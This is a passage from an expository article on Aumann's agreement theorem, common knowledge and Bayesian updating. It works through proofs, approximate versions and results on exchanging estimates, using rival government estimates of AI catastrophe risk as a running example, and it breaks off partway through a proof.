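# Agreeing to disagree: common priors and why rival estimates of catastrophic risk diverge

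## Probabilities, evidence and shared knowledge

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about whether two people can keep assigning different probabilities to the same event once each knows the other's estimate. Everyday experience suggests that they can, even for years.

Suppose government A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%, and government B puts it at 0.1%. Their delegations meet and exchange figures, and neither government changes its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, brought together two real groups with similar estimates. One put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

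In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, however different the evidence behind them. So if A and B meet both conditions, their estimates should not still be 20% and 0.1%.

### Degrees of belief

A probability here is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. There are no past centuries with advanced AI from which to count how many ended badly, so A's 20% can only express how confident A is. A credence can be roughly understood as a betting price. Someone who is 20% confident of an event should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A would therefore pay up to $20 for a ticket on catastrophe and B up to ten cents, though a catastrophe might prevent either from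 collecting.

Betting also gives a reason why degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person is 75% confident that a claim is true and 30% confident that it is false. She will therefore pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100, so she loses $5 whatever happens. Critics object, for example, that a person who hates gambling may refuse a ticket at any price, but philosophers have also defended the same laws in other ways, such as by appealing to the accuracy of beliefs. The laws require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they don't determine which probabilities she should start with.

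A *prior* is the probability a person gives an event before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability after updating on it. Both terms are relative to that evidence, so yesterday's posterior becomes today's prior when a new report comes in. In Aumann's theorem, the prior is the probability before either party has learned anything the other has not. A's official estimate from last year would not count as a prior in that sense, because A had already used its own intelligence reports to form it.

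### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the step from prior to posterior, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of p gives odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of q convert back to a probability of q/(1 + q). A's 20% amounts to odds of 1 to 4, and B's 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. The rule also needs the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

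posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Doping posterior odds*, from the University of Dundee, gives the example of a drug test for athletes. Out of 10,000 athletes, 200 are doping, so the prior probability that any one of them is doping is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A positive result is 19 times as likely for an athlete who is doping as for one who is not. If an athlete tests positive, multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 49, or a probability of about 28%.

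Counting athletes gives the same answer. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 athletes dope, and that the test flags 95% of the dopers and 5% of everyone else, a ratio of 19. It then flags 190 dopers and 490 clean athletes, so 190 of the 680 flagged athletes, or 28%, are dopers. The evidence is fairly strong, but a flagged athlete is still probably clean because so few athletes dope.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The ratios for separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the pieces are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Orloff and Bloom's MIT course notes, *Bayesian Updating* (2022), use the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. They assign one outward sign of the disease a ratio of 10 and another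 a ratio of 9. Having both signs multiplies a patient's odds of having the disease by 90, but the chance is still only about 0.6%.

By the same arithmetic, B would need new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to move from 0.1% to 20%. B could not reach that ratio simply by multiplying together the likelihood ratios of every report A has read, because B has probably read some of them already, and two reports that rest on a single source should count once.

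### Where a gap can come from

Two estimates can differ because the parties have different information, started with different priors, or have different events in mind, or because someone has reasoned badly.

Suppose two anti-doping officials are discussing the athlete who tested positive. One has seen the result and says 28%, while the other has not and says 2%. Showing the second official the result would close the gap, but telling him his colleague's figure may be enough. If he knows that she also started from 2% and reasons well, he can work out that she must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, and he should move to 28% himself without asking what the evidence was. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) similarly describes a friend's opinion as a summary of what the friend knows. It is therefore odd for B to hear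 "20%" and keep the same estimate.

If both officials see the result, but one starts from 2% and the other from 20%, Bayes' rule takes the first to 28% and the second to 83%, and neither has made a mistake. But many apparent differences in priors are really differences in information. If the second official starts at 20% because of rumours about the athlete's team, he can pass the rumours on. A true difference in priors is what remains after the parties have shared all such information. The game theorist John Harsanyi thought reasonable people could not differ in this way, while subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is consistent with the laws of probability.

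Errors are different, because a person who sees her own error will normally want to correct it. An official who hears that a positive result is 19 times as probable from a doper as from a non-doper might conclude that the odds of doping are 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. She has mistaken the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds by leaving out the prior, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

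People can even misjudge whether evidence counts for or against a claim. In another example from Orloff and Bloom, two people have left blood at the scene of a crime, one of type O and one of type AB. The suspect, Oliver, has type O, as do 60% of the local population, while only 1% have type AB. The blood counts slightly in Oliver's favour, though most people would probably count the match against him. If Oliver was there, the other person must have had type AB, which has a probability of 1%. If two strangers were there, the probability that one had type O and the other type AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 1.2%. The likelihood ratio for Oliver having been there is therefore about 0.83.

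Aumann considered errors a possible reason why people who respect each other still disagree. He meant systematic biases, such as a tendency to disregard unpleasant information, rather than simple arithmetic mistakes. Each side in a dispute will find it easy to attribute such biases to the other.

The remaining possibility is that the two parties are answering different questions. This is a concern with AI because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports, people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same forecasters about both "catastrophe", defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction", defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

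A disaster that killed seven billion of the world's roughly eight billion people in a year would far exceed the threshold for a catastrophe but fall nearly a billion deaths short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses a stricter definition of extinction, under which no living human remains, and argues that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to reach all the widely scattered survivors. The five-year limit also affects what counts as a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether either would qualify.

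Whether an estimate refers to catastrophe or extinction makes a large difference for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters in the tournament (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave a median of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction from the same cause, which is more than fifty times smaller. Two people who agreed on every question about nuclear war could appear to disagree widely if each quoted a different one of these figures. For AI, the change of definition moved the medians by a factor of only four to six. If A means catastrophe and B means extinction, the difference in definition accounts for some of their 200-fold gap, but on these figures probably not most of it.

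Aumann's theorem assumes that two parties share a prior, update correctly and estimate the probability of the same event. Their estimates can then differ only because they have different information, and if the estimates are common knowledge, they must be equal.

### Mutual and common knowledge

Suppose a laboratory's AI system fails a safety test and the laboratory keeps quiet about it, but governments A and B each find out through their own spies. The failure is now *mutual knowledge* between the two governments, which means only that each of them knows about it. Neither government knows whether the other does.

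Then the laboratory's director announces the failure at a conference, with both delegations sitting in the front row. Neither delegation learns anything new about the test, but the failure is now *common knowledge*, meaning that A knows that B knows, B knows that A knows, A knows that B knows that A knows, and so on without end.

Nobody has to work through this endless chain one level at a time, and Aaronson remarks that people can rarely reason reliably past three or four levels. In Aumann's account, it is enough that both parties are present when the event happens and see each other there. Private messages do not have this effect. If the director had told each delegation separately, the failure would have remained only mutual knowledge. If he had also told A privately that B had been told, A would know that B knows, but B still would not know whether A knows.

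A well-known puzzle suggests that these extra layers make a practical difference. Aaronson explains it with two children who both have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not her own. A teacher asks them to stand if they know their own forehead is muddy. Neither stands, and repeating the request changes nothing. The teacher then announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both could already see. She asks again, and neither stands. She asks once more, and both stand.

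Each child has reasoned that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen this, concluded from the announcement that she was the muddy one, and stood up at the first request. Because the other child stayed seated, each child knows that her own forehead is muddy. This argument did not work before the announcement, because a child who saw a clean forehead would have had no reason to think anyone was muddy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has a version for any number of people, in which diners have barbecue sauce on their faces and a cook makes the announcement, then keeps ringing a bell. If k diners are messy, they all reach for their napkins at the kth ring.

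The distinction in the forehead example also applies to estimates. If A's spies steal B's figure and B's spies steal A's, both governments know both numbers, but the theorem does not yet apply because the figures are not common knowledge. Aumann gives a case in which one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can continue to disagree because the person whose estimate is 1/3 is not sure that the other knows it.

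If A and B instead read their estimates aloud to each other, and each trusts the other to mean what it says, the estimates become common knowledge. Without that trust, only what they said is common knowledge, and B may still wonder whether A believes the "20%" it announced.

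## Aumann's agreement theorem and its proof

Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence", because he thought it mathematically trivial once the right framework was in place. The proof takes only a few lines, but the framework needs more explanation because it represents what two people know, and what they know about each other's knowledge, as sets of possibilities.

### States, partitions and the meet

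Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards, marked α, β, γ and δ, and lays it face down. Each card stands for a *state*, one complete way things could be. Ann and Bob both think the four cards are equally likely, so their common prior gives each state a probability of 1/4. The dealer then whispers to Ann whether the card is one of α and β or one of γ and δ. He whispers to Bob only whether it is δ. Both know in advance what kind of hint the other will get.

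Ann's *information partition* therefore has two cells, {α, β} and {γ, δ}, while Bob's has the cells {α, β, γ} and {δ}. A person knows which of her cells contains the true state but cannot tell the states inside it apart. She knows something is true if it is true in every state in that cell. Her posterior for an event is the event's share of the cell's prior probability, so if Ann hears "α or β", she gives α a probability of 1/2.

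Now suppose the card is α. Ann and Bob both know that it is not δ, but this is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out γ, and if the card were γ, Ann could not rule out δ. So for all Bob knows, Ann thinks the card might be δ.

Aumann calls one state *reachable* from another if a chain of overlapping cells, alternately Ann's and Bob's, leads from one to the other. Grouping all the states reachable from each other gives a new partition, the *meet*. It is the finest partition that is coarser than both Ann's and Bob's, so each of its cells is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Bob's. Something is common knowledge if it is true in every state in the meet's cell that contains the true state.

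In the card game, every state is reachable from every other, so the meet has a single cell containing all four cards. The only facts about the card that are common knowledge are those true of all four. If the dealer added a fifth card, ε, and told both players aloud whenever it came up, the meet would have a second cell, {ε}, because neither player could confuse ε with the other cards.

In this model, the two partitions are common knowledge, as Aumann pointed out. He thought this assumption did not make the model less general, because the description of a state can include what each person learns in it. If Bob suspects that the dealer sometimes gives Ann an extra hint, each card can become two states, one with the hint and one without.

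### The proof

Let E be any event, and suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for E is a and Bob's is b. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, which do not overlap. Call them C₁, C₂ and so on. Because it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is a, it must be a in every state in M, and so in every one of these cells. For each cell, then:

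P(E and Cᵢ) = a × P(Cᵢ)

Adding up these equations for all of Ann's cells in M gives:

P(E and M) = a × P(M)

Dividing by P(M) shows that a is the probability of E given M. M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, and his posterior is b in each, so the same steps show that b is the probability of E given M. Since Ann and Bob have the same prior, these probabilities are equal, and a = b.

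The argument uses only a fact about averages. If 40% of the pupils in every class of a school wear glasses, 40% of the whole school wears glasses. If the school regroups the same pupils into sports teams and the percentage is the same in every team, it must also be 40%. Ann's cells correspond to the classes and Bob's to the teams.

Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's estimates and still differ, one at 1/2 and the other at 1/3. It uses the same partitions as the card game. Let E be the event that the card is α or δ, and suppose the card is α. Ann knows that the card is α or β, so she gives E a probability of 1/2. Bob knows that it is α, β or γ, so he gives E a probability of 1/3.

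Ann knows Bob's estimate, because he would have the same information whether the card was α or β. Bob knows Ann's estimate, because hers would be 1/2 whichever hint she got. But Bob cannot rule out γ, and if the card were γ, Ann would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. Bob's estimate is therefore not common knowledge, and the half of the proof that concerns him fails. His estimate is 1/3 in one of his cells and 1 in the other, and only the weighted average of the two equals Ann's 1/2. If Bob announced his estimate, this would change, because Ann would then know that he knew she had heard it.

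### What agreement does not guarantee

The theorem applies only when the two probabilities are themselves common knowledge, and common knowledge that they differ is not enough. Consider a coin example adapted from *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997). Bob has looked at the coin and Ann has not. It is then common knowledge that Ann's probability for heads is 1/2 and that Bob's is either 0 or 1. They can therefore have common knowledge that they disagree, as long as Bob doesn't reveal which probability is his.

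People can agree without having the same reasons. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. Whatever that result, each gives a probability of 1/2 to the coins matching, so their probabilities are common knowledge. The probabilities are equal, as the theorem requires, yet Ann and Bob have no evidence in common. If they showed each other their coins, they would know whether the coins matched.

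The agreed figure can also be further from the truth than the prior was. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who both start by assigning a 75% probability to a false proposition. They run different experiments and exchange estimates until their figures are common knowledge, at which point both are at 7/9, or about 78%. Neither has made a mistake, but the evidence they happened to get was misleading, and agreeing on what it implied could not correct for that.

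The averaging argument extends from probabilities to expected values, so it also applies to bets. According to Bonanno and Nehring, if two people share a prior and care only about their expected winnings, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet. In the first section's example, government A would pay up to $20 for a ticket on catastrophe that B would value at ten cents, so both should be glad for B to sell A the ticket for $10. But if they shared a prior and A learned that B was eager to sell, A would have to ask what B knows.

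### Four further assumptions

Harvey Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that two people who continue to disagree after telling each other their estimates don't necessarily have different priors, because the proof depends on four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each of them updates by *conditionalization* (moving from prior to posterior as Bayes' rule requires), that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and that both update only on truths.

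Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior, update correctly on true information, and know what they know, but still disagree because they lack common knowledge of one of these facts.

Lederman's case about priors involves two people, Evens and Odds, and can be illustrated with a die roll. Evens learns whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, while Odds learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Both estimate the probability that the number is even. Evens always says 1/2. Lederman represents uncertainty about a person's prior by letting the prior vary with the state. If the roll is low, both start from a prior on which all six numbers are equally likely, so Odds says 1/3. If it is high, Odds instead has a prior on which 5 is four times as likely as each other number, so he again says 1/3.

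His figure is therefore common knowledge, and so is hers. Suppose the roll is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior, and Odds knows this. But he can't rule out that the roll was 3. If it were 3, Evens would think it might be 4, and if it were 4, their priors would differ. This small doubt about what Evens knows is enough to let them hold 1/2 and 1/3 even though both figures are common knowledge.

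The two people can still disagree if they have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior they share. Lederman gives a second case, where this happens and their estimates are 2/3 and 1/2. He suggests that even perfectly rational people could be in this position, for example if the right prior depended on physical facts that nobody was sure of.

Lederman's example for conditionalization uses six equally likely states and the event {1, 6}. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and either way he says the event's probability is 1/3. Diotima learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. She correctly says 1/2 in the first case, but in the second she would update incorrectly and say 1/2 when she should say 1/4. If the true state is 1, both have updated correctly, but Arnheim knows that Diotima would have said 1/2 in any case, so hearing it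 gives him no reason to change his estimate.

The assumption that people know what they know is less familiar. Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. If it measures 10 by 10 cm, she can rule out 11 by 10.5. But she cannot rule out 10.5 by 10.5, and if it were that size, she could not rule out 11 by 10.5. So she knows that the rectangle is not 11 by 10.5, but she doesn't know that she knows it.

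The sets of possibilities she might be left with therefore overlap, but the proof adds up cells that don't overlap. Lederman's experiment has six possible rectangles, four of which count as "extreme". Whichever rectangle Clarisse sees, she gives a probability of 1/2 that it is extreme, while Walter, who sees nothing, gives 2/3. Lederman then adds two scenarios in which a card tells Clarisse that the rectangle is one of two sizes. With the card, she does know what she knows, but Walter cannot tell whether she has seen one. Their estimates still differ, at 1/2 and 5/8.

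Bonanno and Nehring report that the theorem still holds without the related assumption that people who don't know something know that they don't know it.

Lederman's case about truth is the simplest. There are two states, α and β. One person, Yes, is certain of β in both states, and another, Maybe, considers both states possible. If β is the true state, neither believes anything false. But Maybe gives α some probability, because he thinks Yes might be mistaken, while Yes gives it none, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

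Most of these cases depend on carefully chosen numbers. If Diotima's faulty estimate had been 0.6 instead of 1/2, Arnheim could have worked out from her estimate which cell she was in. On hearing 1/2, he would have known that the state was 1 or 2 and moved to 1/2 himself. Lederman admits that some of his examples feel artificial, though he thinks more realistic versions would only be harder to write down. The case of Yes and Maybe is harder to dismiss, because it works with any prior that gives both states some probability. It requires only that one party is certain and the other thinks this certainty could be misplaced, a situation that must be common between governments that rely on secret sources.

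### When knowledge is not quite common

Common knowledge of the estimates is a demanding condition. A delegate may have misheard a figure, or wonder whether the other side heard it correctly. If any such doubt made the theorem fail completely, it would have little practical use.

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that an approximate version of the theorem holds when knowledge is replaced with *p-belief*. A person p-believes something if she gives it a probability of at least p. Something is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors cannot differ by more than 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit to 1 − p. For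 p = 0.95, the original limit is 0.10 and Neeman's is 0.05. When p is 1, both limits are zero, as in Aumann's theorem.

Neeman's proof follows Aumann's closely but replaces the single cell M with two sets of states, one for Ann and one for Bob. Each person's posterior is the same throughout their own set, so by the averaging argument it equals the probability of the event given that set. The two sets may differ, but at least a fraction p of the probability of each lies in their overlap. If m is the probability of the event given the overlap, both posteriors must lie between pm and pm + (1 − p). With p = 0.95 and m = 0.4, for example, both must be between 0.38 and 0.43.

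Neeman also gave an example showing that this bound can't be improved in general. For p = 0.95, it amounts to drawing a ball from an urn that holds 1 red ball, 19 white and 1 black. Ann learns only whether the ball is black, and Bob learns only whether it is red. If the ball is white, Ann is certain that it isn't black. Bob can rule out only red, so he gives "not black" a probability of 19/20, or 0.95, which is exactly 0.05 lower than Ann's.

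The bound limits the difference between two estimates, not their ratio, so estimates of an unlikely catastrophe can differ by a large factor and still satisfy it. In the urn example, Ann's probability that the ball *is* black is zero and Bob's is 5%. Someone who thinks a disaster impossible and someone who gives it a 5% chance can therefore share a prior and have common 0.95-belief in each other's figures. Government A's 20% and government B's 0.1% differ by 19.9 percentage points, so if A and B shared a prior, their estimates could not be common p-belief for any p above 0.801. So a little doubt about whether the figures had been communicated could explain a disagreement between 5% and 0.1%, but not the one between A and B.

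Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two numbers, δ and ε, to measure how far an event is from being common knowledge. They look for a set of states that each person can identify from her own information with an error of at most a fraction δ of the set's probability. At most a fraction ε of the set may lie outside the event. If δ and ε are small enough, the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

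Converting common 0.95-belief into these terms gives a limit of 0.15, three times Neeman's. The limit is looser, but the result also covers cases in which the possible states form a continuum. Any exact estimate then typically has a probability of zero, so Pawlowitsch and colleagues work with ranges. They show that if people share a prior, and it is common knowledge only that their estimates lie within certain ranges, those ranges must overlap. Governments might be more willing to disclose a range than a figure, but if A's range were 10–30% and B's were 0–1%, the ranges would still conflict with the theorem.

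These bounds don't address Lederman's argument, because they all assume a single prior and correct updating, as Aumann's model does. Evens and Odds have common knowledge of each other's estimates, so p is 1 and Neeman's bound would require their estimates to be equal. Their estimates differ by 1/6 because they lack common knowledge about the prior.

### Agreement without probabilities

The averaging step also applies to conclusions that are not numbers. Bonanno and Nehring retell a story by the economist Michael Bacharach in which two detectives from the same police school investigate a murder separately. They may find different clues, but they would draw the same conclusion from the same clues. The night before their reports are due, they tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. Once their plans are common knowledge, they must be the same.

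The *sure-thing principle* replaces averaging here. For example, if a detective would arrest the butler whatever a stain's blood type turned out to be, she should arrest him without waiting for the lab results.

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that Bacharach's result needs a stronger principle than this example suggests. In their version there are three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who has cleared exactly one of them must arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has cleared nobody must make no arrest. Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans no arrest. From Columbo's plan, Maigret can infer only that Columbo has cleared either B or C, so he still can't clear anyone. The two continue to differ, although their rule is consistent with the principle as illustrated by the blood example.

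Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, looked for the minimal conditions a measure of belief must meet for Neeman's bound to hold. A *plausibility measure* gives events values that need not be numbers, or even all be comparable with each other. Pacuit and Yang found that the values of mutually exclusive events must be addable, since otherwise a "gap" between two beliefs has no meaning. They also require a form of the averaging step. If an event's plausibility lies between two values in each of several separate cells, it must also lie between them in the cells combined.

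Under these conditions, they prove one version of the bound for measures that also allow a suitable kind of multiplication. A second version replaces multiplication with two conditions on how plausibilities compare, one of which is that the reliability of the two parties' beliefs can always be ranked. The results cover several alternatives to ordinary probability, but where the conditions fail, the corresponding theorem typically fails too or becomes trivial. So two governments that rated a danger only as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" could not assume that the bound applied to them. They would first need a rule for adding such ratings.

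## How exchanging estimates leads to agreement

Aumann's theorem covers two people whose estimates are already common knowledge. Aumann remarked that people who keep telling each other their estimates will continue until the estimates are equal, but he did not show that the exchange would end. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that it does end if the two people share a prior and their information partitions have finitely many cells.

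### The card game as a conversation

Suppose again that the dealer has drawn α, Ann has heard "α or β", and Bob has heard only that the card is not δ. They take turns announcing their estimates of the probability that the card is α or δ.

Ann says 1/2. She would have said the same after the other hint, so Bob learns nothing. Bob says 1/3. He would have said 1 if the card were δ, so it is now common knowledge that the card is not δ. Ann says 1/2 again. If she had heard "γ or δ", she would now know that the card was γ and would have said 0. Bob therefore rules out γ, leaving α and β, and he also says 1/2.

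Ann announced 1/2 both times, but Bob learned something only from the second announcement, because his own announcement in between had changed what she would have said if the card had been γ.

*Rational Dialogues*, a later paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), states the rule that Ann and Bob are following. When the listener hears an estimate, they discard every state in which the speaker would have announced a different one. An announcement can therefore split the listener's cells but never merge them, and a finite set of states allows only a finite number of splits. Once Ann and Bob have each made an announcement that splits none of the other's cells, later announcements can't change anything. Both estimates are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

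Ann and Bob agree because each works out what the other must have seen. In the card game, they end at Ann's original figure instead of a compromise between 1/2 and 1/3. The forum post *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* distinguishes this from haggling, where a buyer who offers 10 and a seller who asks 90 may settle in between because each gives a little ground.

### Long stalemates

With more cards, the same game can look like a deadlock. Suppose there are nine equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 9, and the dealer draws the 1. The dealer tells Ann whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and tells Bob whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that the card is 1, 5 or 9.

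| Turn | Speaker | Estimate | Cards newly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1/3 | none |
| 2 | Bob | 1/4 | 9 |
| 3 | Ann | 1/3 | 7 and 8 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/4 | 5 and 6 |
| 5 | Ann | 1/3 | 4 |
| 6 | Bob | 1/3 | none |

Ann and Bob repeat the same conflicting estimates for five turns, and then Bob agrees with Ann. Each repetition after the first turn rules out some possibilities, just as the children with muddy foreheads learned something each time the others stayed seated. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such a stalemate can last for any number of rounds.

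An outsider with only a transcript can conclude very little from it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite sequence of estimates could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The one exception is a sequence in which one person announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree, because announcing certainty amounts to claiming a proof. In one of their examples, both people repeatedly announce 1/4 and then both switch to 3/4.

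If governments A and B exchanged estimates of 20% and 0.1% for decades, the record alone would not prove that either was irrational or that their priors differed. But the theorem constructs a set of states and a prior to fit each sequence of estimates, and it gives no reason to think that real evidence often fits such a construction. A long stalemate can still be good evidence that something other than private information is causing the disagreement.

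If two people share a prior, one person's reply to the other's estimate should, on average, equal that estimate. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson illustrates this result, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, with an argument about quantum computers. Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. Bob might now move to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but on average he should move to 90%. Because they share a prior, the event has a 90% chance across all the cases in which Alice would announce 90%. Bob's evidence only divides those cases more finely, so his replies across them must also average 90%.

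Aaronson says Alice herself should expect a reply of 90%, which is slightly too strong. In the game with four cards, Ann's first estimate is 1/2, but she knows that the card is α or β, so she can be certain Bob will answer 1/3. His replies average 1/2 only over all four cards, so 1/2 is the average reply that an onlooker should expect after hearing Ann's estimate but not her hint. Even this weaker result is far from ordinary experience because, as Aaronson remarks, people on opposite sides of an argument do not usually enter it expecting to convince or to be convinced.

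### How much evidence a number carries

Ann and Bob can interpret each other's estimates because each knows which hints the dealer might have given. Aumann's own example, which uses a coin of unknown bias, shows what happens when people know less about what evidence the other might have.

Ann and Bob start by considering every bias of the coin equally likely, and they estimate the probability that the next toss will be heads. Someone with this prior who has seen h heads in n tosses should answer (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose first that each has made one toss, and both know this. Ann got heads, so she says 2/3, and Bob got tails, so he says 1/3. Each can tell from the other's answer what the other saw, so both move to 1/2.

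Now suppose Ann tossed HHHT and Bob tossed HTTT, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. Bob cannot tell whether Ann's 2/3 reflects a single head, three heads in four tosses, or a longer sequence, so he may be inclined to give his own tosses more weight. It is no longer obvious that they will agree.

Ann and Bob will reach agreement if they also share a prior about the number of tosses. For example, suppose both know that each of them was equally likely to get one toss or four. When Ann says 2/3, Bob works out from his own tosses that the odds are 21 to 8 that she made only one. He moves his estimate from 1/3 to 13/29, or about 45%. If he had seen only a single tail, he would have moved to about 52%, so Ann can infer from his 45% that he made four tosses and got one head. She now knows that they got four heads and four tails between them, so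 she says 1/2. If she had made only one toss, she would have said 3/7, so Bob can tell that she made four, and he says 1/2 too.

Bob learned from Ann's first figure which way her evidence pointed, but he learned how much evidence she had only from how far she moved in response to him. This took three announcements and some awkward arithmetic, when she could have just said "four tosses, three heads". A government that hears "20%" from another is in a worse position than Bob, because the figure might rest on one intercepted report or on ten years of research, and the two governments have no agreed probabilities for how many reports each has read. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* makes a similar point about people who try to imitate the procedure. Someone who hears that a friend has moved to 70% will often have no idea what to infer, and will do better to ask for the evidence itself.

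### When agreement wastes information

Even when the procedure works perfectly, the agreed estimate can be worse than the one Ann and Bob would reach from their *pooled information*, which is all their evidence combined. This happened when each of them saw only one of two fair coins. Both gave the coins a 1/2 chance of matching, so they would agree at once and stop, although seeing both coins would tell them whether they matched.

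Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argued that such cases are rare. They found that for almost any prior, the first exchange of estimates brings both people to the figure they would have reached by pooling their information. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why with dice. Alex and Bella each roll a die in private and estimate the probability that they got the same number. If the dice are fair, both say 1/6 and learn nothing. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that the chance of each number rises from 16.4% for a 1 to 17.0% for a 6, then each roll leads to a different estimate, and if Alex says 17.0%, Bella knows he rolled a 6.

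This depends on exact figures. If Alex rounded his estimate to the nearest per cent, he would say 17% after a 3, a 4, a 5 or a 6, and Bella could not tell which he had rolled. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe usually round far more coarsely, so their exchange may well lose information that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis would expect it to convey.

People who exchange only their estimates may also not learn whether they have seen the same evidence. In another example from the review, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin moves to about 94%, and they both settle on that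 figure. If they told each other which toss they had seen, the right figure would be 90% if they had seen the same toss and about 99% if they had seen different ones. Governments that rely on some of the same sources face the same uncertainty.

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) identified a condition under which agreement does not waste information. They measure the value of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. Ann's coin is worth nothing to someone who has seen neither coin, because the probability that the coins match stays at 1/2. But for someone who has seen Bob's coin, it reduces the expected squared error from 1/4 to zero. The two coins are *complements*, like a coded message and its key, because each is worth more to someone who has the other.

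Two people's pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if having one never makes the other more valuable. In the extreme case, both people have read the same report, so neither's evidence adds anything to the other's. Frongillo and colleagues require this condition to hold at every stage of the conversation, whatever Ann and Bob have ruled out so far. They proved that when it does, two people with a common prior who nearly agree must also be close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their evidence, however little they have told each other.

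Two observers who report independently on the same laboratory might come close to satisfying this condition. But the condition covers all the evidence the two sides could hold, so a government could not easily check it without knowing what sort of evidence the other side has. If A knows how capable an AI system is and B knows how its safeguards work, seeing the danger may require both pieces of knowledge. Matching estimates would then give little assurance that the two sides had not missed it.

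### The number of messages

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that exchanging estimates eventually leads to agreement, but the exchange might have taken longer than anyone has to talk. Aaronson found that approximate agreement requires fairly little communication. He had expected it to require too much, which would have explained why honest and rational people disagree.

Two people count as agreeing if their estimates are within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If they have a common prior, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree. Coming within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75% (ε = δ = 1/4) takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 5 points with a probability of 95% takes at most 8,000. The bound does not depend on how much they know, so it is the same for two people with a page of notes each and for two intelligence agencies.

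The proof keeps track of the squares of the estimates. When Ann has just announced her estimate and Bob has updated on it, the following holds on average over all the possible states:

average of (Bob's estimate)² = average of (Ann's estimate)² + average of (the difference between them)²

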